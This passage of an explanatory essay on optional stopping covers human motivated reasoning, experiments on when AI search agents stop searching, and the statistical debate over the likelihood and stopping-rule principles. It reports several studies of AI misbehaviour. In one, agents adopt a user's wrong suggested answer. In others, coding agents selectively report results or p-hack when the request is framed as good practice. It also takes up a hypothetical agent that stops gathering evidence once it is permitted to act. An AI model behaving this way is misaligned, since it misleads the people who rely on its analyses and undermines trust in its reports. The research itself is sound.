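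Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, similarly argues that trying fifteen versions of a prompt before settling on one is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but that readers need to know about it, because the researcher may have kept the version that gave the expected result. To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or an effect in the opposite direction.

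An investigator who wants both the freedom to explore and a valid test can explore first, then test the result on new data with the analysis fixed in advance. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl did this after finding a large, significant link between political attitudes and visual perception. They could have published the finding, but they repeated the experiment with a large new sample. They estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of confirming the result if the effect was as large as it had first appeared, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59).

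## How people and AI agents decide to stop

The calculations so far give the maximum an agent could gain by choosing when to stop. Experiments on how people and AI agents actually stop have measured several things that are easy to confuse. An inquirer can stop badly, at a point that has little to do with the quality of its evidence. It can stop in a biased way, sooner when the evidence favors one answer than when it favors the other. Or it can stop in order to be permitted to act, because the evidence has reached a threshold and another check might undo that. An inquirer may stop badly without favoring either answer, or stop in a biased way without having anything to gain by it.

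### People and unwelcome results

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez looked for biased stopping. In one experiment, people judged another student's intelligence from information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they had made up their minds. According to an account quoted by Decision Science News, people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, looking for information that would let them say something nice.

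Ditto and Lopez had people test their own saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed color. They told some people that a color change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. People in the first group, for whom an unchanged strip suggested illness, waited longer before accepting that the test was finished.

Prior expectations could also explain this behavior, which looks like motivated continuation. Most people expect to be healthy, so someone who believes that healthy people's strips change color has a good reason to give the strip more time. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, raise the same problem about patients who seek a second opinion after bad news. A dire diagnosis is unwelcome, but it is also usually rare and therefore surprising, which is a good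 reason to check it.

One experiment used a game to separate what people want from what they expect. Each of 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt and had to decide whether they were in a telephone factory, which sometimes made televisions, or a television factory, which sometimes made telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they earned points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and received a bonus for being in that kind or a penalty for being in the other. The bonus and penalty didn't depend on their answer, so wishful thinking could only lose them points.

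Participants still leaned toward the answer they wanted. They decided they were in the welcome kind of factory 53.7% of the time, more often than they really were. They watched fewer items before reaching that conclusion and needed a smaller share of those items to support it. They mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 25% of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second study with 92 people had the same results.

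To find out how the bias arose, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of the evidence moves between two boundaries and the person answers when it reaches either one, much as the network agent's probability moves between two stopping levels. The best-fitting model had two biases. One was that the total started 51.2% of the way toward the welcome answer, instead of at the neutral 50%. If the evidence were perfectly balanced, this small head start would lead to the welcome answer 51.2% of the time.

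In the model's other bias, which appeared in 87% of participants, welcome evidence moved the total further than unwelcome evidence did. A longer inquiry tends to erase the effect of a head start, but it doesn't correct for overweighting some evidence. The limit on how often an agent can reach a probability threshold also assumes that the agent weighs its evidence correctly, so the limit wouldn't hold for people with this bias.

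The factory game is good evidence of biased stopping, but it isn't evidence that people stop in order to be permitted to act, because the participants' answers didn't give them permission to do anything.

### Agents that stop too early or too late

Search agents are language models that can run searches and read the results before answering a question. Many are bad at deciding when they have read enough.

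*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which tests how such agents handle evidence. The study examined 28,493 searches by versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and by agents that other groups had trained to search using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. After each search, another language model judged whether the evidence was clear and whether it was enough to answer the question. The table shows how often the agents ended a search in one of two wrong ways.

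| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Base model with examples in its instructions | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents trained to search | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Training reduced early answers by almost half, although the trained agents also failed more often to use good evidence once they had it. They were correct 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time when they answered early, without any support. SeekBench counts evidence as good whichever answer it supports, so these figures measure bad stopping but not bias toward one answer.

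Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found agents that didn't stop when they should have. Their agents had up to eight actions to search a small collection of documents and answer a question. In some runs, the search tool failed without warning and returned paragraphs on unrelated subjects. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The original run continued without the question, so asking it couldn't change what the agent did.

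The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failed tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right, often by relying on what it already knew.

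An agent might reasonably keep searching if it thinks the next result will help, so Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering, but it did so at only 32 of them.

It is hard to tell whether an agent stops because of its evidence or because time is passing. If the tool fails from the start, the number of useless results rises with every step, so an agent that just stops late will seem to be responding to them. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step, some in which every result so far had been useless and others in which an earlier result had been useful but the latest was not. An agent that gives up on a failing source should stop more often in the runs with only useless results.

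The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, stopped less often in those runs, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful is better able to answer. But when the researchers separated the effect of useful results from that of useless ones, an additional useless result still made the three smaller models slightly less likely to answer.

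More information changed when the agents stopped without making them respond properly to the evidence:

- **A stated budget.** When the prompt gave the number of actions left, the smaller models mostly answered on the last one. With a budget of 16 actions instead of eight, they moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and were no more accurate.
- **A stated rule.** The researchers told the models to answer after five useless results in a row. Two of the four open-weight models followed the rule in part, and the other two answered early whatever they had found.
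- **More reasoning.** Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool kept failing, up from 11% without the reasoning mode. But it was just as hasty when the tool was about to recover. If the tool failed only twice, it still answered 47% of the questions before it had seen a single real result.

Taking the decision away from the model did work. The researchers changed the software that ran the agents so that, after five useless results in a row, an agent could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across the different patterns of failure rose from 50% to 60%.

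To exploit optional stopping, an agent has to base its decision to stop on its view of the evidence, and most of these agents did that poorly even when the researchers told them how. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents were deciding whether to abandon a useless source, which may be harder for them than noticing that they have what they need. Most were also small models, and the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any prompting was Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model.

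### Separating what an agent reads from when it stops

Stopping at the wrong time doesn't necessarily favor either answer. To find a bias, a researcher has to measure whether early stopping shifts the evidence toward one side. But an agent that stops early has usually also chosen what to read, which may shift the evidence too.

Choosing when to stop can bias the evidence an agent collects, even if it picks every document at random. Suppose half of a large pool of documents supports a claim, scored +1, and half opposes it, scored −1, so the average score is 0. An agent reads one document, stops if it supports the claim, and otherwise reads one more before stopping. Half the time it stops after one document with an average of +1. A quarter of the time it ends with one document of each kind and an average of 0, and a quarter of the time with two opposing documents and an average of −1. Over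 many searches, the mean of these averages is +0.25. A careful Bayesian would notice that one document is weak evidence, but a reader told only that "all the evidence" supported the claim would be misled.

The experiments in *Search Shapes Conclusions* tested the effects of choosing what to read and choosing when to stop separately. Agents investigated 200 medical questions, each with a fixed pool of studies. Each study had a score between −1 and 1 for whether it had found that a treatment decreased or increased some outcome. The agent chose which studies to read in half the runs, and software chose them at random in the other half. Within each half, the agent decided when to stop in half the runs and had to complete ten rounds in the rest. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each ran all four combinations three times per question, for a total of 4,800 runs.

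When the agents could decide, they stopped after about five rounds on average, half of what was available. The researchers measured how much the choice of studies and the decision to stop each changed the average score of the studies read. To check whether these changes were similar each time they repeated a question, they used a correlation that is close to 0 if the change is mostly noise and 1 if it is the same every time. The correlation was only about 0.10 for stopping but about 0.68 for the choice of studies, so on a given question the studies an agent chose tended to tilt the evidence the same way in each run.

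The paper doesn't give the average size of the stopping effect. The low correlation suggests that early stopping scattered the results without consistently pushing the answer to a given question in one direction. The correlation could miss a bias that shifted the answers to every question by the same amount, though agents have no obvious reason to prefer studies that found an increase, regardless of what was measured. The agents had no stake in any of the questions, so the experiment couldn't show how they would decide to stop if they did.

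### Correcting for early stopping

*Search Shapes Conclusions* also describes a method that uses the documents one agent read to estimate what the whole pool supports. The method gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to reach, so the log has to record the probability of choosing each document and the probability of continuing after each round.

The probability that a language model will decide to stop isn't normally known, so in one set of experiments the software randomized the decision. The search ended with probability 0.75 if the model recommended stopping and 0.1 if it recommended continuing.

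Suppose the agent in the example above can read at most two documents and recommends stopping whenever the first one supports the claim. After a supporting document, the search continues only a quarter of the time, so the second document counts four times, once for itself and three times for the searches that stopped. After an opposing document, the search continues 90% of the time, so the second document counts about 1.1 times. The estimate is the sum of the weighted scores divided by two, the most documents the agent could have read. Over many searches it averages 0, the correct figure for the pool, while the ordinary average would be about +0.16.

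With only a few documents, these weights can make the estimate vary widely. The full method therefore combines them with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search begins. On the medical questions, it reduced the average error by 9.2% compared with averaging the scores of the documents the agent had read.

The part of the correction that deals with stopping made little difference to the error. In simulations where stopping depended on what the agent had read, leaving it out produced an average error of about 0.009 on the scale from −1 to 1, whereas leaving out the correction for a biased choice of documents produced an error of about 0.08. In tests on 36 debate topics, where half or more of the pool might take one side, the average error was 0.310 with the stopping correction and 0.315 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

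The method also fails for an agent that *always* stops when what it has read is favorable, such as the network agent that stops whenever it reaches 0.9. None of its searches continue past that point, so there are none to give extra weight to. The company could use the correction only if its software overruled some of those stops at random.

### A wrong suggestion and a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a reason to favor one answer. They wrote collections of short documents about fictional people and events so the models couldn't already know the answers. In the test for confirmation bias, each collection contained some documents supporting the right answer and others supporting a wrong one. The agent could search or open a document up to eight times in total. In some runs, the user added a wrong suggestion to the question: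 "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

The table compares runs with the wrong suggestion to runs with no suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means documents supporting the right answer. All figures are decreases in percentage points.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs that found counter-evidence | Runs that opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
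| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The affected models failed at different stages. The two GPT models often answered without having found any document that contradicted the user. Qwen3-Next usually found one but was much less likely to open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened one, but in about 45% of those runs it still gave the user's wrong answer. The three larger Claude models were unaffected.

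Either biased stopping or biased searching would produce the pattern seen in the GPT models. An agent that searches for "Maren Corvane" gets documents that mention that name, and the simple keyword search made this especially likely. Xiao and Yu measured what the agents found, opened and answered, but did not test the decision to stop separately. They also point out that an agent may follow a user's suggestion out of trust or a tendency to please, without becoming attached to the answer.

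Telling models to look for evidence against the leading answer helped some of them. Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. MiniMax M2.5 also opened counter-evidence more often, by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A company that makes its agent search longer can't assume the agent will use what it finds.

The order of the search results also affected the agents. In another test, the first page of results included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the agent had three actions, enough to search once and open both. Most of the models were more likely to give the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first. In that order, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 runs, and never gave the wrong answer in those runs. In the other 142, it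 gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. Of all these results, this one looks most like an agent stopping once it has something to report.

People who have already put work into a failing plan often stick with it, and Xiao and Yu used the sunk-cost test to find out whether agents do the same. They began some runs with a record of ten earlier searches that followed a false trail, and others with a record of ten searches of about the same length on unrelated matters. They then checked whether the agent's own searches ever moved to the trail that led to the answer.

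Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch after a false trail than after the unrelated searches. For seven of them, the difference was about 4 to 17 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, had a much larger drop, from switching 87% of the time after the unrelated searches to 23.5% after the false trail. With no earlier record, it switched every time.

Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that the agents were defending their own decisions, which is one explanation of the sunk-cost effect in people. More likely, they were continuing the pattern they were shown. This is a poor way to decide whether to continue, but it is not selective continuation, because the agents did not find the earlier results unwelcome.

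### Looking for a result in fixed data

An analyst with a finished dataset can still practice optional stopping by trying different analyses and stopping at one that gives the desired result.

For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which AI coding agents analyzed data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused when the researchers openly asked for a significant result. But when the researchers asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates and presented this as responsible reporting of uncertainty, the agents tried many analyses and picked out a large estimate. The study shows that agents can carry out a biased search when the request is framed as good practice, but it gives little sign that they do so unprompted.

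A hint about the desired answer can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), an article for software developers, describes a study in which a prompt that favored a hypothesis raised the share of verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistics but changed which results it reported. It omitted the rule for deciding whether the evidence was good enough, rather than applying a weaker version.

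The article also describes a test in which the coding agent Codex judged whether published findings could be reproduced. A prompt that encouraged it to confirm the findings raised its accuracy on reproducible ones from 62.1% to 74.1%, but lowered its accuracy on irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. Assuming Codex always gave one verdict or the other, it was about six times as likely to judge a finding reproducible when the finding was reproducible as when it was not. With the encouraging prompt, it was less than twice as likely. A manager who asks an agent to "confirm the attack" could similarly weaken the agent's evidence.

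Luo and colleagues' auditor looked for several flaws, including choosing experiments by their test scores. This is selective reporting after the experiments have finished, so it doesn't show how an automated research system decides to end them.

### Stopping for permission

None of these experiments tested whether an agent stops in order to be permitted to act. Such a test needs an agent that wants to do something, a threshold it must reach first, and a free choice of when to stop gathering evidence. People in the factory game had a preference and could choose when to stop, but they didn't have to reach a threshold before they could act. The search agents could also stop when they liked, but no action depended on the result. In the 640 coding sessions there was pressure to reach a threshold, but it came from the user, and the data were fixed.

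In a survey by Leslie John and colleagues, some psychologists admitted stopping early once they had the result they wanted. Researchers often need a significant result to publish. There is no comparable evidence on whether AI agents also stop once they have the result they want.

An honest agent's inquiries can also often end just above its threshold, because it stops when further evidence is no longer worth its cost. A better test would change only the threshold. Suppose the network agent has reached a probability of 0.92 and could still run the maintenance check for $10,000. With the costs used earlier, the check is worth about $31,000 to the company, so an honest agent would run it whether the threshold was 0.9 or 0.95. An agent that only wanted to cut the partner off would run the check if the threshold were 0.95, because it would still need more evidence, but would skip it if the threshold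 were 0.9.

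## Whether the stopping rule changes what the data support

Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin favors heads. The p-value depends on why they stopped. If they had planned to toss the coin twelve times, it is about 0.073. If they had planned to continue until the third tail, it is about 0.033, which is below the customary level of 0.05. Berger and Wolpert (1988) use this example in *The Likelihood Principle*, where they argue that the plan should not affect what the tosses show.

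Both p-values measure how often a fair coin would produce at least as many heads as were observed. Under the twelve-toss plan, nine or more heads occur in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences. Under the third-tail plan, nine or more heads come before the third tail when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails, which happens in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences.

The probability of the result itself also differs between the plans, but in a simpler way. If θ is the coin's probability of landing heads, then the probability of nine heads and three tails is:

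twelve-toss plan: 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³

third-tail plan: 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³

Nine heads and three tails can occur in 220 orders, and 55 of these end in a tail, as the third-tail plan requires. The result is therefore four times as probable under the twelve-toss plan, whatever θ is. This factor cancels when we compare one value of θ with another, so under either plan the result is about 4.8 times as probable from a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time as from a fair one.

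Savage made the same point in 1962 with red-eyed and white-eyed fruit flies. One biologist examines a fixed number of flies, and another continues until finding a fixed number with red eyes. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, sets these numbers at twelve and three. If both biologists find nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, their p-values differ just as they do for the coin. Savage thought the two records were exactly the same evidence about the fly population.

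### The likelihood and stopping rule principles

The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the evidence the data provide about the quantity, so two results with proportional likelihood functions are equivalent evidence. Berger and Wolpert add that the unknown quantity must be the same in both experiments, the statistical model must be taken as correct, and the choice of experiment must not itself be a clue to the quantity's value.

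P-values violate the principle because calculating one means adding up the probabilities of results that didn't occur, such as ten heads or eleven.

The stopping rule principle follows from the likelihood principle. Suppose that after each item of evidence the network agent stops with some probability, which may depend on everything in the record so far. Let sₖ be the probability of stopping after item k, and let f be the probability of the items themselves. The probability that the agent obtains a particular record of n items and stops there is:

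f(record) × (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ₋₁) × sₙ

The truth about the partner affects f. It doesn't affect the stopping terms, because each depends only on what is in the record. When we divide the probability of the record under "attack" by its probability under "innocent", the stopping terms cancel:

likelihood ratio = f(record, if attacking) / f(record, if innocent)

An agent that stops as soon as its probability reaches 0.9 has a stopping probability s of 0 below that threshold and 1 at or above it. Its record has the same likelihood ratio as an identical record from an agent that decided in advance to collect n items. This holds for any noninformative stopping rule. If the agent stopped because of a tip that it left out of the record, the stopping terms could depend on which hypothesis is true and might not cancel in the likelihood ratio.

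Bayesians satisfy both principles if their prior doesn't depend on the plan, because the data affect the posterior only through the likelihood function. Some default priors do depend on the plan. With the priors that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended, the posterior mean of θ is 0.73 under the twelve-toss plan and 0.76 under the third-tail plan.

### Birnbaum's argument

Frequentists, who judge a statistical method by how often it would lead to errors in repeated use, could reject the likelihood principle. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum made this harder by deriving the likelihood principle from two other principles that many frequentists accept.

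Under the *sufficiency principle*, two results of an experiment are equivalent evidence if they have the same sufficient summary. Statisticians call a summary of the data sufficient if, once we know it, the probabilities of the remaining details are the same under every hypothesis. For example, if twelve coin tosses produce nine heads, all 220 possible orders are equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so the order gives no further evidence about the bias.

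Under the *weak conditionality principle*, the result of an experiment chosen at random provides the same evidence as if that experiment had been the only one available. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, describes a version of an example by the statistician David Cox, in which a coin toss decides which of two instruments a researcher will use. One has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of a million. Suppose the researcher is testing whether the true value is zero and gets a reading of 3. The p-value is about 0.003 for the precise instrument and 0.998 for the other. Their average, about 0.5, describes neither measurement well.

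Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* (2015), shows why it would be odd to let an instrument you might have used, but didn't, change what your data support. In his example, you win a coin toss for the laboratory's good thermometer and get the same reading as your colleague John, who owns an identical one. John says that his result is significant and yours isn't, because you might have had to use the bad thermometer. But if John had won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago, the same reasoning would count against his result too.

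Birnbaum's proof combines the two principles. Applied to the coin, it has four steps:

1. Imagine that someone draws lots, with equal chances, to choose between the twelve-toss plan and the third-tail plan, and then carries out the chosen plan.
2. Suppose they get nine heads and three tails. The chance that they were following the twelve-toss plan is 220 / (220 + 55), or 80%, whatever the coin's bias. A summary that leaves out the plan is therefore sufficient for this result. By the sufficiency principle, the result is equivalent evidence whichever plan they drew.
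3. By the conditionality principle, each plan's result is the same evidence as it would have been if nobody had drawn lots.
4. Nine heads and three tails are therefore the same evidence under both plans, even without the lottery.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihood functions, so anyone who rejects the likelihood principle must reject at least one of Birnbaum's premises. Berger and Wolpert note that the principle also implies both premises.

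Birnbaum later turned against his conclusion, calling it "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He objected that likelihoods alone gave researchers no way to control how often they would misinterpret their data. In the end, he accepted the principle only for comparing two specific hypotheses chosen in advance.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the proof fails because a frequentist can't apply both premises to the same result. If the analysis ignores which plan the person drew, the p-value for nine heads is the average of 0.073 and 0.033, or about 0.053. When the plan is known, the conditionality principle rules out this average and requires 0.073 for the twelve-toss plan or 0.033 for the third-tail plan.

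Mayo says that Birnbaum's conclusion requires treating the average as equal to each of the separate figures. That would be legitimate only if the figures were already equal, which is what he was trying to prove. In her view, the argument either contradicts itself or is circular. She also points out that the lottery is imaginary and that, under the conditionality principle itself, we should ignore an irrelevant lottery.

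Gandenberger replies that Mayo treats Birnbaum's premises as instructions for calculating. The premises only identify results that are equivalent as evidence, and claims of equivalence can't contradict one another. In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid objects that Mayo's conditionality principle isn't Birnbaum's. Bjørnstad (2014), in a comment with the same title, also thinks she misunderstood the argument, and *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) concludes that the proof is correct.

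The replies seem right about the logic. Suppose the person actually drew lots. A frequentist who reports 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan, follows the conditionality principle but treats two results with the same sufficient summary differently. One who reports 0.053 in both cases follows the sufficiency principle but violates conditionality. Mayo shows that frequentists can reasonably use each principle for its original purpose, but not that a p-value can satisfy both as Birnbaum meant them.

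### Gandenberger's new proof

Other critics accepted the logic but restricted the premises. In 1970 James Durbin proposed applying the conditionality principle only to features of the experiment that remain in the shortest sufficient summary. The choice of plan in the coin example isn't in that summary, so the third step fails. In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed not applying the sufficiency principle to experiments chosen by lot, which blocks the second step.

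Gandenberger's proof avoids both restrictions, apart from some special cases that he considers unimportant. He keeps a general version of the conditionality principle and replaces sufficiency with a premise about experiments that take place in one or two stages. Suppose a spinner has several regions of unknown size, but we know the red regions together cover exactly half of it. We could spin it once, or we could toss a fair coin to choose between the red half and the rest, and then spin a smaller spinner showing only the chosen half. Each region has the same probability either way, so landing on it should be the same evidence about the sizes of the regions.

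In the coin example, let P be the unknown probability of nine heads under the twelve-toss plan. Suppose a spinner's upper half has a region for each possible result of that plan, sized in proportion to its probability. The region for nine heads then covers P/2 of the whole spinner. The lower half includes a region that covers 1/2 − P/2, so together these two regions also cover half the spinner.

We can now describe landing on the nine-heads region in two ways:

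- A fair coin selects the upper half, and the twelve-toss plan then produces nine heads.
- A fair coin selects the half made up of the two special regions, and a yes-or-no draw then produces a "yes" with probability P.

By Gandenberger's premises, nine heads under the twelve-toss plan are the same evidence as a "yes" from that draw.

A similar spinner works for the third-tail plan. Nine heads are a quarter as probable under this plan, so their region covers P/8. If we pair it with a region that covers 1/8 − P/8, the two cover a known eighth of the spinner, and the nine-heads region again makes up a fraction P of that area. Nine heads under this plan are therefore equivalent to the same "yes", and so to nine heads under the twelve-toss plan.

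Gandenberger acknowledges that Mayo's objection, if sound, would also apply to his proof. A critic could also reject the premise about spinners, but would then have to claim that the number of stages matters even when every probability is the same.

### The case for ignoring the plan

Savage first heard the stopping rule principle from the statistician George Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous that a professional could propose something so wrong. Ten years later, he was so convinced of the principle that he could hardly believe anyone resisted it.

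Many people were persuaded that the stopping rule does not change what the data support because otherwise evidence would depend on private intentions. Suppose two lab partners watch the same twelve tosses, one intending to stop after the twelfth and the other at the third tail. They would report different p-values, although neither intention affected how the coin landed. Berger and Wolpert find it strange to analyze hard data by guessing what an experimenter was thinking beforehand.

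The principle also gives researchers more freedom over when to stop. In 1963, the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, writing with Savage, said that researchers could stop because they were tired, the phone rang or their funds had run out, or even because they had a casual impression that the data had proved their point. A frequentist who stops for such reasons may find it hard to say what would have happened if the data had been different.

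Berger and Wolpert also argue that taking the stopping rule into account can make estimates less accurate. In the coin example, the natural estimate of θ under the twelve-toss plan is 9/12, or 0.75. Under the third-tail plan, the last toss must be a tail, so a frequentist who wants an estimate that is correct on average leaves that toss out and uses 9/11, or about 0.82.

Suppose the person draws lots to choose the plan and gets a sequence of nine heads and three tails that ends in a tail. That exact sequence is equally probable under both plans. Always guessing the midpoint, about 0.784, gives a smaller average squared error than switching between 0.75 and 0.82 according to the plan. If the true value is 0.7, for example, the average squared error is 0.0071 for the midpoint and 0.0082 for switching. The midpoint has the same advantage whatever the true value is.

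Fletcher replies that this argument also depends on the conditionality principle, which he is willing to give up. He argues that if evidence depends on how reliable the whole procedure is, choosing between two experiments by lottery and running the one selected can provide different evidence from running that experiment alone. Rejecting the principle lets him avoid Birnbaum's conclusion, but he then has to explain why John was wrong about the thermometers.

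### The case for counting the plan

Mayo and her fellow philosopher Michael Kruse argue that data support a claim only if they come from a procedure that could have shown the claim to be false. In their view, a procedure hasn't tested a claim if it would probably have produced an equally favorable result had the claim been false.

In Mayo's example, a researcher checks the average after every observation and stops when it is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at observation 169. A second researcher plans 169 observations in advance and gets the same average. If the true mean is zero, the second researcher had a 5% chance of a result at least that far from zero, while the first had a more than 37% chance of stopping by observation 169 and was certain to stop eventually. Mayo says that reporting the same strength of evidence for both discards something relevant.

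She also rejects the complaint about private intentions. In *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), she considers a researcher who plans 100 observations, carries out the plan and gets a p-value of 0.02. Critics suggest that a frequentist would have to raise the p-value if the researcher *might* have continued after a disappointing result. Mayo denies this, because only the procedure the researcher followed counts, whatever the researcher was tempted to do.

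This works well when there is a written plan. Without one, the procedure includes what the researcher would have done with different data, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe. A commenter on Mayo's article likewise notes that people who disagree about what the researcher would have done will disagree about the p-value. But the answer isn't purely private, because an agent's disposition to continue after a clean scan is a fact about the agent that its operator can sometimes discover by running it again.

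Fletcher tries to state the objection in terms that Bayesians can accept. He returns to the flies and considers two possibilities, that 50% or 60% of them have white eyes. An experimenter catches flies until the evidence favors 60% or they have caught seven. If the true figure is 50%, they get evidence favoring 60% about 73% of the time. An experimenter who always catches one fly, or always seven, gets such evidence only 50% of the time. Under the stopping rule principle, a single white-eyed fly is the same evidence from the flexible experiment as from the one-fly experiment. Fletcher thinks that such a large difference in reliability should affect the evidence.

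A Bayesian can answer that the experimenter has obtained only very weak evidence. One white-eyed fly gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of the 60% hypothesis, which would raise that hypothesis's probability from 50% to about 55%. If it takes seven flies to get a favorable result, the ratio is only about 1.06. Strong evidence is subject to the limit from the earlier section, under which the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 21 in favor of a false hypothesis is at most one in 21.

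This answer works less well for the improper prior discussed earlier, which gives equal weight to every value of a mean and lets a persistent sampler reach a foregone conclusion. Berger and Wolpert reply that equal weights imply zero was never especially plausible. Someone who thinks the mean could well be exactly zero should give that value a substantial prior probability.

Data with a small p-value can still make the null hypothesis more probable. Suppose a mean has a 50% prior probability of being exactly zero, and otherwise its prior is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 10. If 10,000 observations with a variance of 1 have an average three standard errors from zero, the p-value is about 0.003, but the probability that the mean is exactly zero rises from 50% to about 78%.

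Bayesians need a sensible prior to guard against foregone conclusions, but they don't need to consider the stopping rule. Mayo's approach requires knowing the rule instead of having a prior. For a company checking its agent's work, either the prior or the rule could be harder to get right.

### Bayesian measures that depend on the plan

In 2003 the philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out that not every Bayesian has to accept the stopping rule principle. As Fletcher explains, the usual argument that they must assumes that how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis's prior and posterior probabilities. Some proposed measures of confirmation also depend on the probability of the evidence, which can vary with the stopping rule. In a later essay, Steel argues that the likelihood principle has more than one interpretation, and asks which one a Bayesian has to accept.

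One such measure comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap:

confirmation = P(evidence) × (posterior − prior)

Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three-quarters of the time. After nine heads and three tails, the probability that it is biased rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 under both plans. The probability of this result is about 0.156 under the twelve-toss plan and 0.039 under the third-tail plan. Carnap's measure of confirmation is therefore about 0.051 under the first plan and 0.013 under the second.

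The stopping rule now matters, but not in the way a frequentist would want. The twelve-toss plan provides four times as much confirmation of bias, although its p-value is higher.

Carnap's measure also depends on how much irrelevant detail the evidence includes. If the record lists the exact order of the twelve tosses, the probability of the evidence under the twelve-toss plan is 220 times smaller, and so is the confirmation. The order is not evidence about the bias, so this seems a serious drawback to accept in order to make the stopping rule matter. Listing the order also removes the difference between the plans if the sequence ends in a tail, because that exact sequence is equally probable under both.

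*Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024) compares six measures of confirmation. Noninformative stopping rules sometimes affect three of them, including Carnap's. They never affect the other three, which respectively use the difference between posterior and prior, the logarithm of their ratio, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The paper concludes that these three are better.

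Switching measures wouldn't affect an agent with a probability threshold of 0.9, because the posterior is 0.83 under both plans.

### Where the two sides agree

Nobody in this dispute defends testing repeatedly and reporting the final p-value as if it came from a single test. Berger and Wolpert warn that stopping when the data look good can be a serious error for anyone who uses frequentist measures of evidence. Mayo would correct the p-value for the earlier tests, whereas Berger and Wolpert would give it up.

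Both sides also apply their principles only within a statistical model they accept for the purpose. Mayo notes that a supporter of the likelihood principle can still check the data for signs that the model is wrong. If the agent's model leaves out innocent partners with unusual backup systems, the company can accept the likelihood principle without trusting the resulting likelihood ratio.

Fletcher finds that all parties agree reliability matters in designing an experiment. They disagree about whether it still matters to the evidence once the data have been collected.

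Gandenberger defends the likelihood principle but warns against using it to dismiss frequentist methods. The principle concerns which results are equivalent as evidence, and people may choose a method for other reasons. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, for example, defended their tests as rules for making decisions with known error rates. The company makes that kind of choice when it decides what its agent may do. Daily significance tests would cut off the same number of innocent partners, whichever side is right about the evidence in each file.

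## What a verifier can infer from the decision to stop

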